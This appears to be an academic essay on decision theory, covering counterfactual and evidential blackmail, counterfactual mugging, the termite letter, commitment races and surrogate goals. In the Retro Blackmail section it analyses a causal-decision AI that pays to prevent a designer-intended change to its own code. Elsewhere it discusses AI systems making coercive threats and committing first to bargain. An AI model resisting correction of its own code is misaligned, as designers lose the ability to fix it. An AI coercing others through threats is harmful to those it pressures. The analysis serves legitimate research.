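Besides Newcomb's predictor, who gives money away, Soares and Fallenstein describe one who uses her forecasts to extort it. In their Counterfactual Blackmail problem, an AI system has grown rich by trading on the stock market, and an AI researcher gets hold of its source code. She has a reputation for honesty, and the code lets her predict perfectly what the system would do in a simple situation. She has also written a computer virus that would crash the market and cost her and the system at least $150 million each. Once released, the virus lies dormant for a day, and only a payment of $100 million from the system within that day will stop it. She would send the system proof of the release together with her demand. But she is very risk-averse, so she will release the virus only if she is quite sure that the system will pay.

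Ellsberg (1968) pointed out in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* that threats tend to be implausible because carrying them out hurts the threatener too. The researcher avoids this problem by releasing a virus that will go off unless the agent pays, so she has no further decision to make after the release.

Once the message has arrived, the agent loses $100 million if it pays and $150 million if it refuses, and neither act can undo the release. CDT therefore recommends paying. EDT does too, because the agent has already seen the proof, so refusing would not be evidence that the researcher had held back. The researcher can predict this from the code of an agent that follows either theory, so she releases the virus and collects her money. An agent whose code made it refuse would never have received the message and would have lost nothing.

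CDT recommends building an agent that refuses to pay, even though it recommends that the finished agent pay. Before the researcher has the code, the agent's design is one of the causes of her forecast. Building an agent that refuses causes her to keep the virus to herself, while building one that pays costs $100 million.

### Choosing a policy before looking

Soares and Fallenstein think that people who say the agent should refuse are comparing policies, where a policy assigns an action to every observation the agent might make. The agent will either receive the demand or not, and only its response to the demand matters, so the two policies to compare are paying and refusing. The agent works out what would happen under each from the beginning, including what the researcher would forecast. If its policy is to pay, she foresees this and releases the virus, and the agent loses $100 million.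 If its policy is to refuse, she foresees that and does nothing, and the agent loses nothing, so refusing is better. The agent chooses its policy before considering what it has actually observed, and then follows it, so it refuses if the demand has somehow arrived.

CDT and EDT instead take the observation into account first and then compare the acts that remain. Soares and Fallenstein argue that policy selection never does worse, because an agent choosing among policies can always choose the policy of responding to each observation as CDT would, while a CDT agent can't always act on the best policy. This is true if we measure success from before the observation, averaging over everything the agent might see. A causal theorist will say that an agent who has seen the virus should no longer care about that average.

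It does seem strange for an agent to set aside what it can see. Soares and Fallenstein suggest that it is acting as if it could not tell whether it was really seeing the virus or was only part of the researcher's forecast of what it would do if it saw one. Some causal theorists take this possibility literally, as Neal did for Newcomb's problem. On his assumptions, the agent has an even chance of being the simulation and cares about the real agent's money. If the agent is real, refusing costs it $50 million more than paying. If it is the simulation, refusing stops the release and saves the real agent at least $100 million. Refusing is therefore better by at least $25 million on average, and CDT recommends it. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, study how far this reasoning extends beyond Newcomb's problem. The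 reasoning does not obviously help against a researcher who analyses the agent's code without simulating anyone.

The idea of choosing by policy predates the virus cases. Soares and Fallenstein trace it to the philosopher David Gauthier, who argued for it in 1994, and note a similar 2010 proposal by Christopher Meacham. It is also the first of the two ideas behind updateless decision theory (UDT). In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai (2009) described an agent that knows its own source code and asks what would follow if that code returned a particular output for a particular input. The agent never discards the possibilities that its input seems to rule out, which is why the theory is called updateless. FDT's proponents also prefer a version of it that chooses among policies.

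### How accurate the blackmailer has to be

A perfect predictor makes the case for refusing look easier than it is, because an agent that would refuse never receives the demand. Suppose instead that the researcher errs at the same rate e for payers and refusers. An agent that would pay receives the demand with probability 1 − e and loses 100(1 − e) million dollars on average. An agent that would refuse receives it with probability e and loses 150e million dollars on average. Refusing is the better policy when 150e is less than 100(1 − e), so when e is below 40%.

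| Error rate | Average loss of an agent that would pay ($ million) | Average loss of an agent that would refuse ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 0 |
| 10% | 90 | 15 |
| 40% | 60 | 60 |
| 45% | 55 | 67.5 |

If the demand is M and the damage is D, refusing is the better policy when the blackmailer's error rate e is below M / (M + D). The smaller the demand is relative to the damage, the more accurate the blackmailer must be for refusing to be the better policy. In an example from *Factors of extortion scenarios*, Alice can press a button that destroys all of Bob's $10,000 at a cost of $500 to herself, and she threatens to press it unless he sends her $1,000. If she decides whom to threaten by predicting how they will respond, a policy of refusing is better for Bob only when her error rate is below 1,000 / 11,000, or about 9%.

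The two kinds of error need not be equally common. If the agent refuses, the researcher loses $150 million herself, so even if she were indifferent to risk, she would release the virus only when she was more than 60% sure of payment. Since she is very averse to risk, she will probably leave many payers alone to avoid a few refusers. If she releases the virus against half of the payers and one in twenty refusers, payers lose $50 million on average and refusers lose $7.5 million.

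### An agent that repairs itself

CDT recommends building an agent that refuses, but Soares and Fallenstein argue that a CDT agent with access to its own code will correct only some of the faults in its decision theory and will resist correcting the rest. If they are right, designers still need to settle on a decision theory, because they cannot rely on even a capable system to correct all the faults in its own.

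Their example uses the Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy, where each program gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. At time 1, a CDT agent can rewrite itself. At time 2, somebody copies it. At time 3, each of the two resulting programs can rewrite itself, and at time 4 they play. A rewrite at time 1 will affect both programs, so CDT recommends becoming a program that cooperates with its copy. If the agent doesn't rewrite itself then, each program at time 3 treats the other's decision as independent of its own. Cooperating therefore looks worse by 1, as before, and CDT recommends staying as it is.

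The agent has the same preferences and faces the same payoffs at both times, but it traces the effects of its choice from a different point in time. Soares and Fallenstein use the term "optimization target" for an agent's preferences together with its method for working out what would happen under each act. A CDT agent's target changes over time because at each moment the agent counts only what it can affect from then on.

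A CDT agent can foresee this drift and will want to stop it. At any time t, CDT recommends that the agent rewrite itself to always choose whatever would have had the best effects as seen from t. The rewritten agent does well in every Newcomb-like problem that begins after t. If a predictor scans it the next day, she will find a one-boxer and fill the box. But it does as badly as before in problems that began before t, so if she scanned it the day before the rewrite, it will still take both boxes. According to Soares and Fallenstein, EDT is unstable in a similar way.

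This matters because Newcomb-like problems in an agent's past may not be rare. Anyone with an old copy of its code can create one.

### Retro Blackmail

In Retro Blackmail, the virus, the damage and the demand are the same as before, but the agent has a chance to rewrite itself after the researcher has taken its original source code and before she decides whether to release the virus. The agent knows the whole situation. The researcher knows the agent will have this chance, so she uses the original code to predict whether it would rewrite itself and what the resulting agent would do.

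The agent would like to be the kind of program that rewrites itself to refuse, because the researcher would then leave it alone. But to a CDT agent the forecast is already out of reach, as it depends on the old code and not on anything the agent does now. The agent's losses, in millions of dollars, look like this:

| | She has forecast payment | She has forecast refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the code alone | 100 | 0 |
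| Rewrite it to refuse | 150 | 0 |

Rewriting its code never helps the agent and may cost it an extra $50 million, so it leaves the code alone. The researcher follows the same reasoning from the original code, predicts that the agent will pay, and releases the virus. Even a rewrite made before she steals the code would not affect her prediction if she is going to base it on the original version.

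If somebody offers to install the refusal for free, an agent that is certain the virus is coming expects the change to raise its loss from $100 million to $150 million. It will therefore pay anything under $50 million to prevent the change; Soares and Fallenstein use $49 million. (If it assigns probability p to a forecast of payment, it will pay up to 50p million.) After paying $49 million to keep its code unchanged and $100 million to the researcher, the agent has lost $149 million, whereas a program of the kind that would have accepted the change would have lost nothing.

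A causal theorist can answer that the agent makes no mistake about cause and effect. The researcher has the old code, and patching the new code won't change what she reads. On this view, turning down the patch is rational for the same reason as taking both of Newcomb's boxes. This defence of CDT as an account of rational choice is consistent, but it doesn't help designers who hoped to let the system choose its own decision procedure. The system would not adopt the procedure they would have wanted, and would pay money to avoid adopting it.

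Policy selection on its own does not solve Retro Blackmail. A version of CDT that compares policies by their effects still has to start from some moment, and the agent's policy at that moment has no effect on a forecast made from an older copy. UDT needs its second idea here, the intervention on the algorithm's output that it shares with FDT. The researcher's forecast changes with that output, so the agent compares only the top left and bottom right cells of the table, a loss of $100 million against no loss, and rewrites itself. (Soares and Fallenstein also show that an agent that searches for proofs about its own code would refuse to pay.)

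### Counterfactual mugging

The best policy can also require an agent to give money away for nothing. In *Counterfactual Mugging*, Nesov (2009) imagines a perfectly honest and reliable predictor called Omega, who tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks you for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives you $10,000, but only if it predicts that you would have paid on tails. Omega now tells you that the coin has landed tails and asks for the $100.

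A policy of paying is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. Paying can be the better policy even if Omega is sometimes wrong. If Omega predicts both payers and refusers correctly with probability r, paying is worth 5,000r − 50 dollars and refusing is worth 5,000(1 − r), so paying is better whenever r is above 50.5%. But you already know that the coin landed tails, and you would gain from being a payer only if it had landed heads. Nesov adds that you will never meet Omega again, that you had no chance to commit in advance, and that no version of you elsewhere is collecting the $10,000.

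According to the LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging*, CDT and EDT both refuse and UDT pays. Dai showed how UDT, his theory, works by writing the case as a short program in which the agent starts with $100 and the coin can fall either way. If the agent's code returns "give $100" when asked, the agent finishes with nothing if the coin falls one way and $10,100 if it falls the other, an average of $5,050. If the agent keeps the money, it finishes with $100 either way. The agent learns which side came up when it is asked for the money, but it pays because it still gives the other side the same weight as before.

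Paying Omega is harder to accept than refusing to pay the researcher. Against a perfect predictor, an agent that always refuses blackmail never suffers for it, while one that always pays Omega loses $100 half the time. In the discussion under Nesov's post, a defender of paying asked readers to imagine that Omega is about to say, "I would have given you $10,000, but I found that you would have refused." Anyone who heard this would wish they had been someone who pays. A critic replied that this treats the two outcomes alike even though one has already happened.

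Another commenter invented a second predictor, No-mega, who gives $10,000 to people who would have refused Omega. Suppose you will meet one of the two, with probability p that it is No-mega. The policy of paying Omega is worth $4,950(1 − p) and the policy of refusing is worth $10,000p, so paying is better only if p is below about 33%. An agent that chooses its policy before looking has to use the credences it had beforehand, so it cannot ignore No-mega once Omega has appeared, as defenders of paying said it could. If it thought the two equally likely, it should keep its $100. A theory of policy selection therefore has to specify which starting credences to use, since an agent's credences before it learned anything might be very odd.

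### Schwarz's dollar

Suppose you have done something that would ruin you if it became public, and you can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1. Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, says that of course you should pay. His blackmailer is an extremely reliable but not infallible predictor, so even someone who would refuse might face the demand. You are also certain that you will never be in such a situation again, so refusing won't deter future blackmail. Under FDT, you should refuse, because people who refuse seldom receive such demands. Schwarz replies that you have already received one, so avoiding blackmail is no longer an option.

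Schwarz admits that this is not much of an objection, because neither side can prove its judgement from premises that the other accepts. His example is also weaker than it looks. If ruin is as bad as losing $1 million, by the formula above refusing is the better policy only while the error rate is below about one in a million, so an FDT agent would pay the dollar to a blackmailer who is 99.9% accurate. Schwarz's point is stronger in the virus case with an error rate of 10%, where FDT does recommend refusing, and an agent that receives the demand by mistake loses $150 million when it could have lost $100 million.

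A commenter on Schwarz's post objected that if the blackmailer predicts perfectly, a follower of FDT can't face the demand, so nothing follows from asking how she would fare. Schwarz answered that he had imperfect predictors in mind. Others have argued that the person facing the demand might exist only hypothetically, in the blackmailer's reasoning. Schwarz replied that he is sure he is real.

As with wealth in Newcomb's problem, the answer depends on which agents one compares. Among agents who have received the demand, payers are $50 million better off than refusers, but refusers are better off among all the agents the researcher considers. Schwarz accepts the second comparison as a guide for an engineer who wants to build an agent that does well over its lifetime. He adds that the engineer should avoid FDT if somebody is punishing its followers. He thinks a better test of a decision theory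 is how well its advice works across a wide range of problems, no matter how the agent came to face them.

He also argues that an engineer who wants an agent to resist blackmail doesn't need FDT. She could build a CDT agent with a sense of pride, or a vengeful one that would rather suffer than let the blackmailer win. Suppose the agent in the virus case regards giving in as an extra loss equivalent to v million dollars. Paying then costs it the equivalent of $(100 + v) million and refusing costs it $150 million, so CDT recommends refusing whenever v is more than 50. The researcher foresees this and leaves the agent alone, as she would an FDT agent.

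Evidence about people supports part of this. *Credible Threats* (Dufwenberg, Li and Smith, 2025) models a person's anger as depending on what she had been led to expect, so that sending a message can commit the sender to a costly punishment. An experiment in which only some participants could send messages supported the model. Emotions can apparently serve as a binding commitment. However, the same mechanism makes threats more believable, so it may help blackmailers as much as their victims.

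Pride also has to be the right strength. An agent with v = 60 would refuse to pay $100 million but would pay $80 million, so the researcher could just lower her demand. To resist every demand, the agent must mind giving in as much as it minds the damage, but then it will refuse to pay even $1 to a blackmailer who has made a mistake. Pride also wouldn't help a CDT agent that lacked it when the researcher took its code, because the agent would see acquiring it afterwards as just as pointless as the patch. Schwarz's proposal is a good answer to the claim that only FDT protects agents from blackmail, but it doesn't define the best act for an agent whose preferences are already fixed, which is what Soares and Fallenstein asked for.

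### If the blackmailer commits first

A policy of refusing protects the agent only because the researcher bases her decision to release the virus on her forecast of that policy. If she has arranged to release it whatever she forecasts, a policy of paying costs $100 million and one of refusing costs $150 million, so policy selection recommends paying.

Suppose the agent cannot tell a researcher who ignores her forecast from one who acts on it. Let k be the share who ignore their forecasts, and assume the others' forecasts are always right. An agent that pays always loses $100 million, while one that refuses loses an average of k × $150 million, so refusing is still the better policy if k is below two thirds. But if the agent can recognise a researcher who has committed herself to blackmail whatever her forecast, it will pay her. Blackmailers then have a reason to commit themselves early and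 make sure their victims know it.

A game that Vladimir Slepnev devised in 2011 shows how an agent can lose in this way by knowing too much. A human and a UDT agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives the number they wrote in dollars; otherwise both get nothing. The agent can simulate the human perfectly. The human cannot simulate the agent, but has heard that it predicts very well, and reasons that it will foresee a 9 and settle for 1. So the human writes 9, and the agent foresees this and writes 1.

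Soares and Fallenstein find this result uncomfortable because the better predictor gets less. The agent has worked out what the human will write and treats it as settled, so it can only choose its best response. The human, who has not worked out the agent's choice in any detail, is free to make a demand. In a discussion of the game under *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma*, readers compared it with Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A car with a rock on its accelerator would beat any driver who wanted to live. Being predictable has the same effect as throwing away the steering wheel, because the other player can see that you will not swerve.

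The prediction does not have to be perfect. In a smaller version of the game, each player writes 1 or 2, and the numbers must add up to 3 or less. If the predictor is right with probability p, writing 2 earns the human an average of 2p dollars, while writing 1 always earns $1. The human should write 2 whenever the predictor is right more than half the time.

The agent would do better if it were known to write 5 whatever it foresaw, because a human who knew this would also write 5. But it would have to adopt that policy without being influenced by what it knew about the human, and if the human had already decided on 9, both would get nothing.

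Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, argues that this could happen to any agents that choose only by the expected consequences of their acts. Such agents will threaten others when it pays and give in to threats when resisting costs more, so whichever commits first can coerce the others. An agent counts as first if it commits before learning what the others have committed to, even if they committed earlier. Becoming updateless amounts to making many commitments at once, so an agent has to decide how long to think before doing so. Thinking longer leads to wiser commitments but leaves the agent exposed to others that have thought less.

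The danger is that two agents may make incompatible commitments. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each resolve to punish bullies and then find that they define bullying differently. One regards any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, and the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Both are standard formulas for fair division. Suppose the two systems are dividing $100 and the second has no use for more than $50. The Nash solution maximises the product of their gains and gives them $50 each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each the same fraction of the most it could get, which is about $67 for the first and $33 for the second. If each insists on the formula that favours it, they demand about $117 between them and end up fighting.

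Kokotajlo is not certain that the problem is serious, and grants that people today seldom make or carry out extreme threats. He thinks AI systems may differ because they could bind themselves simply by altering their code. The problem is serious at least for the argument that UDT and FDT agents are safe from blackmail. That argument assumes that the blackmailer responds to the victim's policy, but a blackmailer who follows UDT has the same reasons to hold firm as her victim.

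### Telling threats from offers

An agent that refuses threats must still be able to trade, so it has to distinguish extortion from trade. In *Extortion and trade negotiations*, the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong compares each outcome with a default, meaning what would have happened if nobody had made a demand. A demand is extortion if the threatener gains most when the victim gives in, the victim would have preferred the default to giving in, and carrying out the threat would leave both worse off than the default. The virus threat meets all three conditions. A seller's threat to walk away from a deal does not, because walking away only returns both sides to the default.

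The payoffs at the moment of choice do not distinguish a threat from an offer. Suppose a stranger has released the virus and the researcher is merely selling a cure for $100 million. The agent still has to choose between losing $100 million and losing $150 million. But the virus would have been released whatever the agent's policy, so a policy of paying loses less than a policy of refusing, and the agent should buy the cure. This suggests a test. The agent faces a threat if it would be better off with a reputation for refusing, and an offer if it would be better off with a reputation for accepting.

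The test works only if the agent knows what the other party would have done otherwise, and people often disagree about that. In Armstrong's example of the Cuban missile crisis, the Americans took the default to be a Cuba without nuclear missiles, while the Soviets took it to be that countries could put missiles on their allies' territory, as the United States had done in Turkey. He also describes negotiators who present a threat as though it were part of the default, by saying they personally mean no harm but may be unable to control their army. *Unpacking the Concept of “Blackmail”* argues that blackmail is not a simple property of a decision problem, and that the advice never to respond to it relies mostly on our intuitions about which situations count.

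Recent work on AI agents examines how they can commit themselves. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that letting agents make binding promises, so that they can cooperate, may also let them make credible threats. Ransomware, for example, works better if the hacker can guarantee to restore the victim's data after payment. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) describes a mechanism that avoids part of this danger. Each agent proposes an action and then says whether it will commit to the joint plan, which binds them only if they all agree. No agent can use the mechanism to commit before the others, though an agent that can rewrite its own code could commit first by doing that.

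Another approach is to make threats less harmful when they do occur. An agent's owner gives it a surrogate goal, something the owner does not care about but the agent protects as carefully as the owner's real interests. For example, the agent might mind the researcher burning her own money as much as it minds a market crash. If burning money costs her less than the virus would, she has reason to threaten that instead, and the owner loses nothing if the bargaining breaks down. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) tests this on agents built on language models, in invented scenarios that specify who makes the threat, what they demand and what carrying it out would cost them. The agent must respond to the substitute threat just as it would have responded to the real one, or the researcher will go back to the virus. A surrogate goal therefore limits the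 damage when the agent doesn't give in, but an agent that would have paid the researcher $100 million still pays it.

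## Blackmail by bad news: the letter that only some people receive

In the virus cases, the researcher has to create a danger before she can charge for removing it. In Evidential Blackmail, another problem from Soares and Fallenstein, a researcher gets $100 million from an EDT agent without threatening it. The agent has heard rumours about the chief executive of a company it has invested in, and assigns a 0.4% probability to a scandal that would force a resignation and cost the agent $150 million. As before, the researcher is honest and predicts the agent perfectly. She has also used information the agent lacks to find out whether there is a scandal.

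She drafts a message that asks for $100 million and explains her whole procedure. Before sending it, she predicts whether the agent would pay on receiving it. Whether she sends it depends on that prediction and on the scandal:

| | No scandal | Scandal |
|---|---|---|
| The agent would pay | Message | No message |
| The agent would refuse | No message | Message |

An agent that receives the message knows it is in one of the two "message" cells, but not which. Under EDT, it reasons that if it pays, there is no scandal and it loses $100 million, while if it refuses, there is a scandal and it loses $150 million. It pays because paying is the better news. The researcher foresees this and sends the message whenever there is no scandal, which is 99.6% of the time.

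Paying gains the agent nothing, because the scandal has either already happened or it hasn't. Before any message arrives, the expected cost of a policy of paying is 0.996 × $100 million + 0.004 × $150 million = $100.2 million. The expected cost of a policy of refusing is 0.004 × $150 million = $0.6 million. Under either policy the agent loses an average of $0.6 million to scandals, but an agent who pays also loses an average of $99.6 million to the researcher.

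### The termite letter

*Cheating Death in Damascus* has a domestic version called XOR Blackmail, after the logician's "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two statements is true. A homeowner has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and accurate predictor finds out whether the rumour is true, and writes to her if and only if exactly one of these statements holds:

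- The rumour is false, and she will pay the predictor $1,000 on receiving the letter.
- The rumour is true, and she will not pay.

Suppose 1,000 owners would pay and 1,000 would refuse, one in ten houses in each group has termites, and the predictor is never wrong.

| | Houses with termites | Letters | Total paid to the predictor | Average loss, owners with a letter | Average loss, all owners |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
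| Payers | 100 | 900 | $900,000 | $1,000 | $100,900 |
| Refusers | 100 | 100 | $0 | $1,000,000 | $100,000 |

Among owners who receive the letter, those who pay are far better off, but only because the predictor doesn't write to payers whose houses have termites. Those payers still have to deal with the damage, and EDT's comparison leaves them out.

In a wiki entry, *termite dilemma*, signed EY, Yudkowsky objects to calling this problem "blackmail", since people don't normally use the word that way. The predictor did not put the termites there and does not offer to remove them. For an owner who would refuse to pay, the letter is a valuable free warning, because she gets one only if she has termites.

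For EDT to recommend paying, the predictor has to be much more accurate in the scandal case than in the termite case. If the researcher in the scandal case is right 99% of the time about both payers and refusers, an agent that refuses after getting the message should give only a 28% chance to a scandal, because scandals are so rare that most messages to refusers are mistakes. Refusing then has an expected cost of about $43 million, which is less than paying would, so EDT recommends refusing. It recommends paying only if the researcher's error rate is below about one in 500. In the termite case, if the owner starts with a 10% credence in termites, a predictor who is right 51% of the time is enough, because the demand is tiny compared with the damage. Paying lowers the owner's credence from about 10.4% to 9.6%, which is worth about $7,200 to her under EDT and costs $1,000.

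### Why CDT and FDT refuse

A CDT agent who has read the letter has some credence q that there are termites. In her causal graph, the termites influence whether the predictor writes, but her present act affects neither the termites nor the letter, so intervening on it does not change q. Paying has an expected cost of $1,000,000 × q + $1,000 and refusing has an expected cost of $1,000,000 × q, so paying is $1,000 worse whatever q is.

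An FDT agent intervenes on the output of her algorithm, which affects both her act and the predictor's forecast. If it returned "pay", she might not have received the letter, but her house would be in the same state. Levinstein and Soares write t for her prior credence in termites, and calculate these values:

U(pay) = −1,001,000t − 1,000(1 − t)

U(refuse) = −1,000,000t

Again, paying is $1,000 worse whatever the credence. But the formula for paying slightly overstates the cost, because it includes the $1,000 even when there are termites. If the predictor never errs, a payer with termites gets no letter and sends no money, so a policy of paying has an expected cost of $1,000 × (1 − t), or $900 for the owners in the table. Refusing is still better unless the owner was already certain she had termites.

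CDT and FDT agents both refuse to pay, but they disagree about what would have happened if they had paid. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine putting this question to an owner who has termites and has refused. A CDT agent answers that she would still have received the letter and had termites, and would have been another $1,000 poorer, which would mean that a perfect predictor had made a mistake. An FDT agent answers that the predictor would have foreseen the payment and never sent the letter. Yudkowsky and Soares see CDT's answer as a symptom of the fault that makes it lose money in other problems.

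### Managing the news

David Lewis complained in 1981 that EDT recommends "an irrational policy of managing the news". Gallow explains in *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News* that Lewis was objecting to favouring acts that bring good news even when they make the world worse than the alternatives would. Paying the predictor is such an act, because it leaves the owner $1,000 poorer and gives her only a reason to believe something that was true anyway.

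For a long time the standard example was the smoking lesion, where smoking is a sign of cancer but not a cause of it. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, people with the lesion get fatal cancer 99% of the time and others 1% of the time. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent and escaping cancer is worth $1,000,000. Suppose nearly everyone with the lesion smokes and hardly anyone else does. EDT then values smoking at about 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000 and refraining at about $990,000, so it recommends refraining. In Newcomb's problem, two-boxing and one-boxing have these same respective values. Under CDT, smoking is $1,000 better whether or not the agent has the lesion.

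The umbrella example introduced Ellery Eells's answer, which is called the tickle defence. The lesion presumably makes people smoke by making them want to, so an agent who notices the craving (the "tickle") already has the bad news. If 90% of people with the craving have the lesion, whether or not they smoke, smoking gives her no further evidence that she has it, and EDT recommends smoking because she enjoys it.

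Yudkowsky and Soares accept this defence and add another. If the agent lives among people who all follow EDT, none of them smoke, so smoking can't be correlated with the lesion. The correlation can hold only if she lives among people who decide differently from her, doesn't know that they do, and doesn't know her own desires. Yudkowsky and Soares call the problem badly confused and recommend that philosophers abandon it. They think the termite letter shows the same weakness in EDT and doesn't have these defects.

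### Does the tickle defence answer the letter?

Soares and Fallenstein claim that Eells's defence does not apply to the scandal message, and Yudkowsky and Soares claim that it doesn't help with the termite letter "in the slightest". The defence depends on the act and the outcome having a common cause, as the act and the cancer do in the lesion case. Once the agent knows enough about how that cause affects her, her act gives her no further evidence about the cancer. In the letter case, the termites and the owner's willingness to pay have no common cause and are unrelated before the letter arrives. But both help to determine whether it arrives, so once the owner has it, each is evidence about the other. Similarly, suppose a lamp lights only when exactly one of two switches is up. If you see that it is lit and find one switch up, you know that the other is down, though neither switch affects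 the other.

This is a good argument if the predictor is infallible. As long as the owner gives both acts some probability, however small, paying means she has no termites and refusing means she has them.

The case against EDT is weaker if the predictor relies on something the owner can observe in herself. Suppose the predictor forecasts payment from timid people and refusal from bold ones, and is wrong about anyone who acts out of character. A timid owner who knows this method can infer from the letter that her house has no termites, whatever she does next, and a bold owner can infer that hers does. EDT advises both to keep their money, so the tickle defence answers this version of the letter. The defence fails only if the forecast follows the final choice more closely than anything the owner can detect in herself beforehand. An infallible predictor guarantees this, but many realistic ones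 would not.

Yudkowsky and Soares also say that ratification does not help EDT, because an owner who knows that she is going to pay will still pay. Ratification is Jeffrey's requirement that an act should still look best assuming one has decided on it. Whether paying meets this requirement also depends on whether the forecast follows the act or the decision. If it follows the act, refusing looks terrible even to someone who has decided to pay. If it follows the decision, someone who has decided to pay can infer that her house is sound and would do better to back out at the last moment, so paying fails Jeffrey's test and refusing passes it.

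*Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* (Isaacs and Levinstein 2024) describes a newer case with no predictor. Captors toss a fair coin to decide whether to torture John (tails) or free him (heads). Before he learns the result, a light flashes in each of two rounds. It is red with probability 90% if the coin landed tails and 10% if it landed heads, and otherwise green. Whenever John sees red, he may pay $1 to ensure that any later light is also red. His captors erase his memory after each round, and he is certain that he makes the same choice whenever he sees red.

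When John sees a red light, his credence in torture is 90% if he is someone who doesn't pay. If he is someone who pays, he may be in the second round, looking at a light he rigged himself, so red is weaker evidence of tails. In a version where the lights also vary in brightness, so that no two look the same to him, his credence in torture is about 86.7% if he pays. Under EDT, he should therefore pay if he minds torture enough, even though his choice has no effect on the coin and payers are tortured as often as anyone else.

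Isaacs and Levinstein think this case supports Lewis's charge more strongly than the termite letter does, because John has to predict only himself. A tickle doesn't help, because what matters is what he actually chooses. The case includes the brightness to avoid a dispute about memory loss. Without it, on one minority view of how to reason about one's place in time, John's credence would be the same whether he paid or not. They say a ratification requirement would plausibly change EDT's advice, but they doubt that such requirements are sound.

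### What evidentialists can say

Arif Ahmed is the best-known living defender of EDT. In the summary of *Evidential Decision Theory* (2021), he recommends thinking about what your decisions reveal instead of what they cause. His earlier book, *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, contains a reply to the dominance argument against paying, which is that paying costs $1,000 more whether or not there are termites. Weirich (2015) explains, in a review with the same title as the book, that Ahmed allows dominance arguments only when the agent's choice is not evidence about the state of the world, while causal theorists require only that the choice not affect it. Because of the letter, paying is evidence about termites, so an evidentialist can say that the dominance argument assumes what it was meant to prove.

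Ahmed also has an example in which ignoring evidence about the past looks foolish. Alice is highly confident that her choices are both determined and free. She must choose between two bets on the proposition that the past causes her to take the second bet. The first bet wins $10 if the proposition is true and loses $1 if it is false. The second wins $1 if it is true and loses $10 if it is false. CDT recommends the first bet because it is $9 better in either case. But if she takes the first bet, the proposition is false and she loses $1, while if she takes the second, she wins $1. Weirich gives the causal theorist's answer, that when Alice loses $1 on the first bet, she would have lost $10 on the second.

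If Ahmed is right about Alice, a settled past is not enough to show that paying the predictor is a mistake. But his example helps less with the letter than with Newcomb's problem. In his example, everyone who takes the second bet ends up richer than everyone who takes the first, and the bets are open to people of both kinds. Owners who pay, by contrast, look richer only if we leave out the owners who never got a letter. Isaacs and Levinstein make a similar point about John. Evidentialists like to ask two-boxers why they aren't rich, but people who pay in John's case get nothing for their money.

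An evidentialist may also dispute the word "ostrich", which Lewis used for EDT's followers. Isaacs and Levinstein report that Ahmed would reserve it for theories that recommend manipulating one's beliefs directly, for example by taking a pill that makes everything seem fine. EDT does not recommend the pill, because taking it is no evidence that things are fine. Isaacs and Levinstein accept this and say their objection doesn't depend on the word. They also think Lewis chose the wrong example when he made his charge about Newcomb's problem. FDT recommends one-boxing there too, though it puts no value on news as such.

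### Choosing before the letter arrives

The calculation at the start of the section suggests a different defence. EDT's own formula gives the figures of $100.2 million and $0.6 million if the agent applies it to policies before it knows whether the message will come. The agent's policy is no evidence about the scandal, which has a probability of 0.4% either way, so EDT recommends a policy of refusing. An EDT agent that foresaw the message would pay up to $99.6 million to bind itself to that policy. It could do so by signing a contract to forfeit more than $50 million if it ever paid the researcher. Paying would then cost more than $150 million, so the agent would refuse even after receiving the message.

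The same change corrects EDT's advice to John. The coin is equally likely to have landed tails whichever policy he has, so judged before he sees any light, a policy of paying only loses him money. The change also helps with the smoking lesion if the lesion works through a craving that the agent can notice. She then compares the policies "smoke if I feel the craving" and "refrain if I feel it". If the lesion affects whether she has the craving but not which policy she adopts, her policy is no evidence about the lesion, and she smokes. If the lesion affects her choice of policy in a way she can't detect, EDT still advises her to refrain.

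The letter case is therefore an argument against updating on the letter and then using EDT. The mistake depends on the update, but updating alone doesn't cause it, because a CDT agent also updates on the letter before choosing, and she refuses to pay. Updating on the letter creates a correlation between paying and having a sound house, and EDT treats that correlation as a reason to pay.

*Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2018) extends EDT in two ways to agents that act and observe repeatedly. An action-evidential agent treats only its next act as evidence about what it will observe next, while a policy-evidential agent treats its whole plan for the future as evidence. Despite its name, the policy-evidential agent still pays, because both agents take into account everything they have observed so far, and they choose alike at a last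 decision, such as whether to pay.

A policy-evidential agent also cannot resolve in advance to refuse, because Everitt and colleagues allow only policies that the agent will still think best when the time comes. In their example, an agent wants to make rain less likely by planning to do something very improbable if it rains. The theory usually rules out this plan, because once it was raining the agent would prefer to do something else. A plan to refuse the researcher fails for the same reason.

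Treating a whole plan as evidence can even make news management worse. In an example from Everitt and colleagues, a parasite makes people want to pet cats, and the agent may pay a doctor to test for it and remove it. The policy-evidential agent plans not to pet any kitten it meets, takes this plan as evidence that it is healthy, and skips the doctor. The action-evidential agent has no such evidence until it meets a kitten, so it sees the doctor. The agent therefore has to judge its policies from a position before the letter and then keep to the best one even when paying looks better, which Everitt and colleagues rule out.

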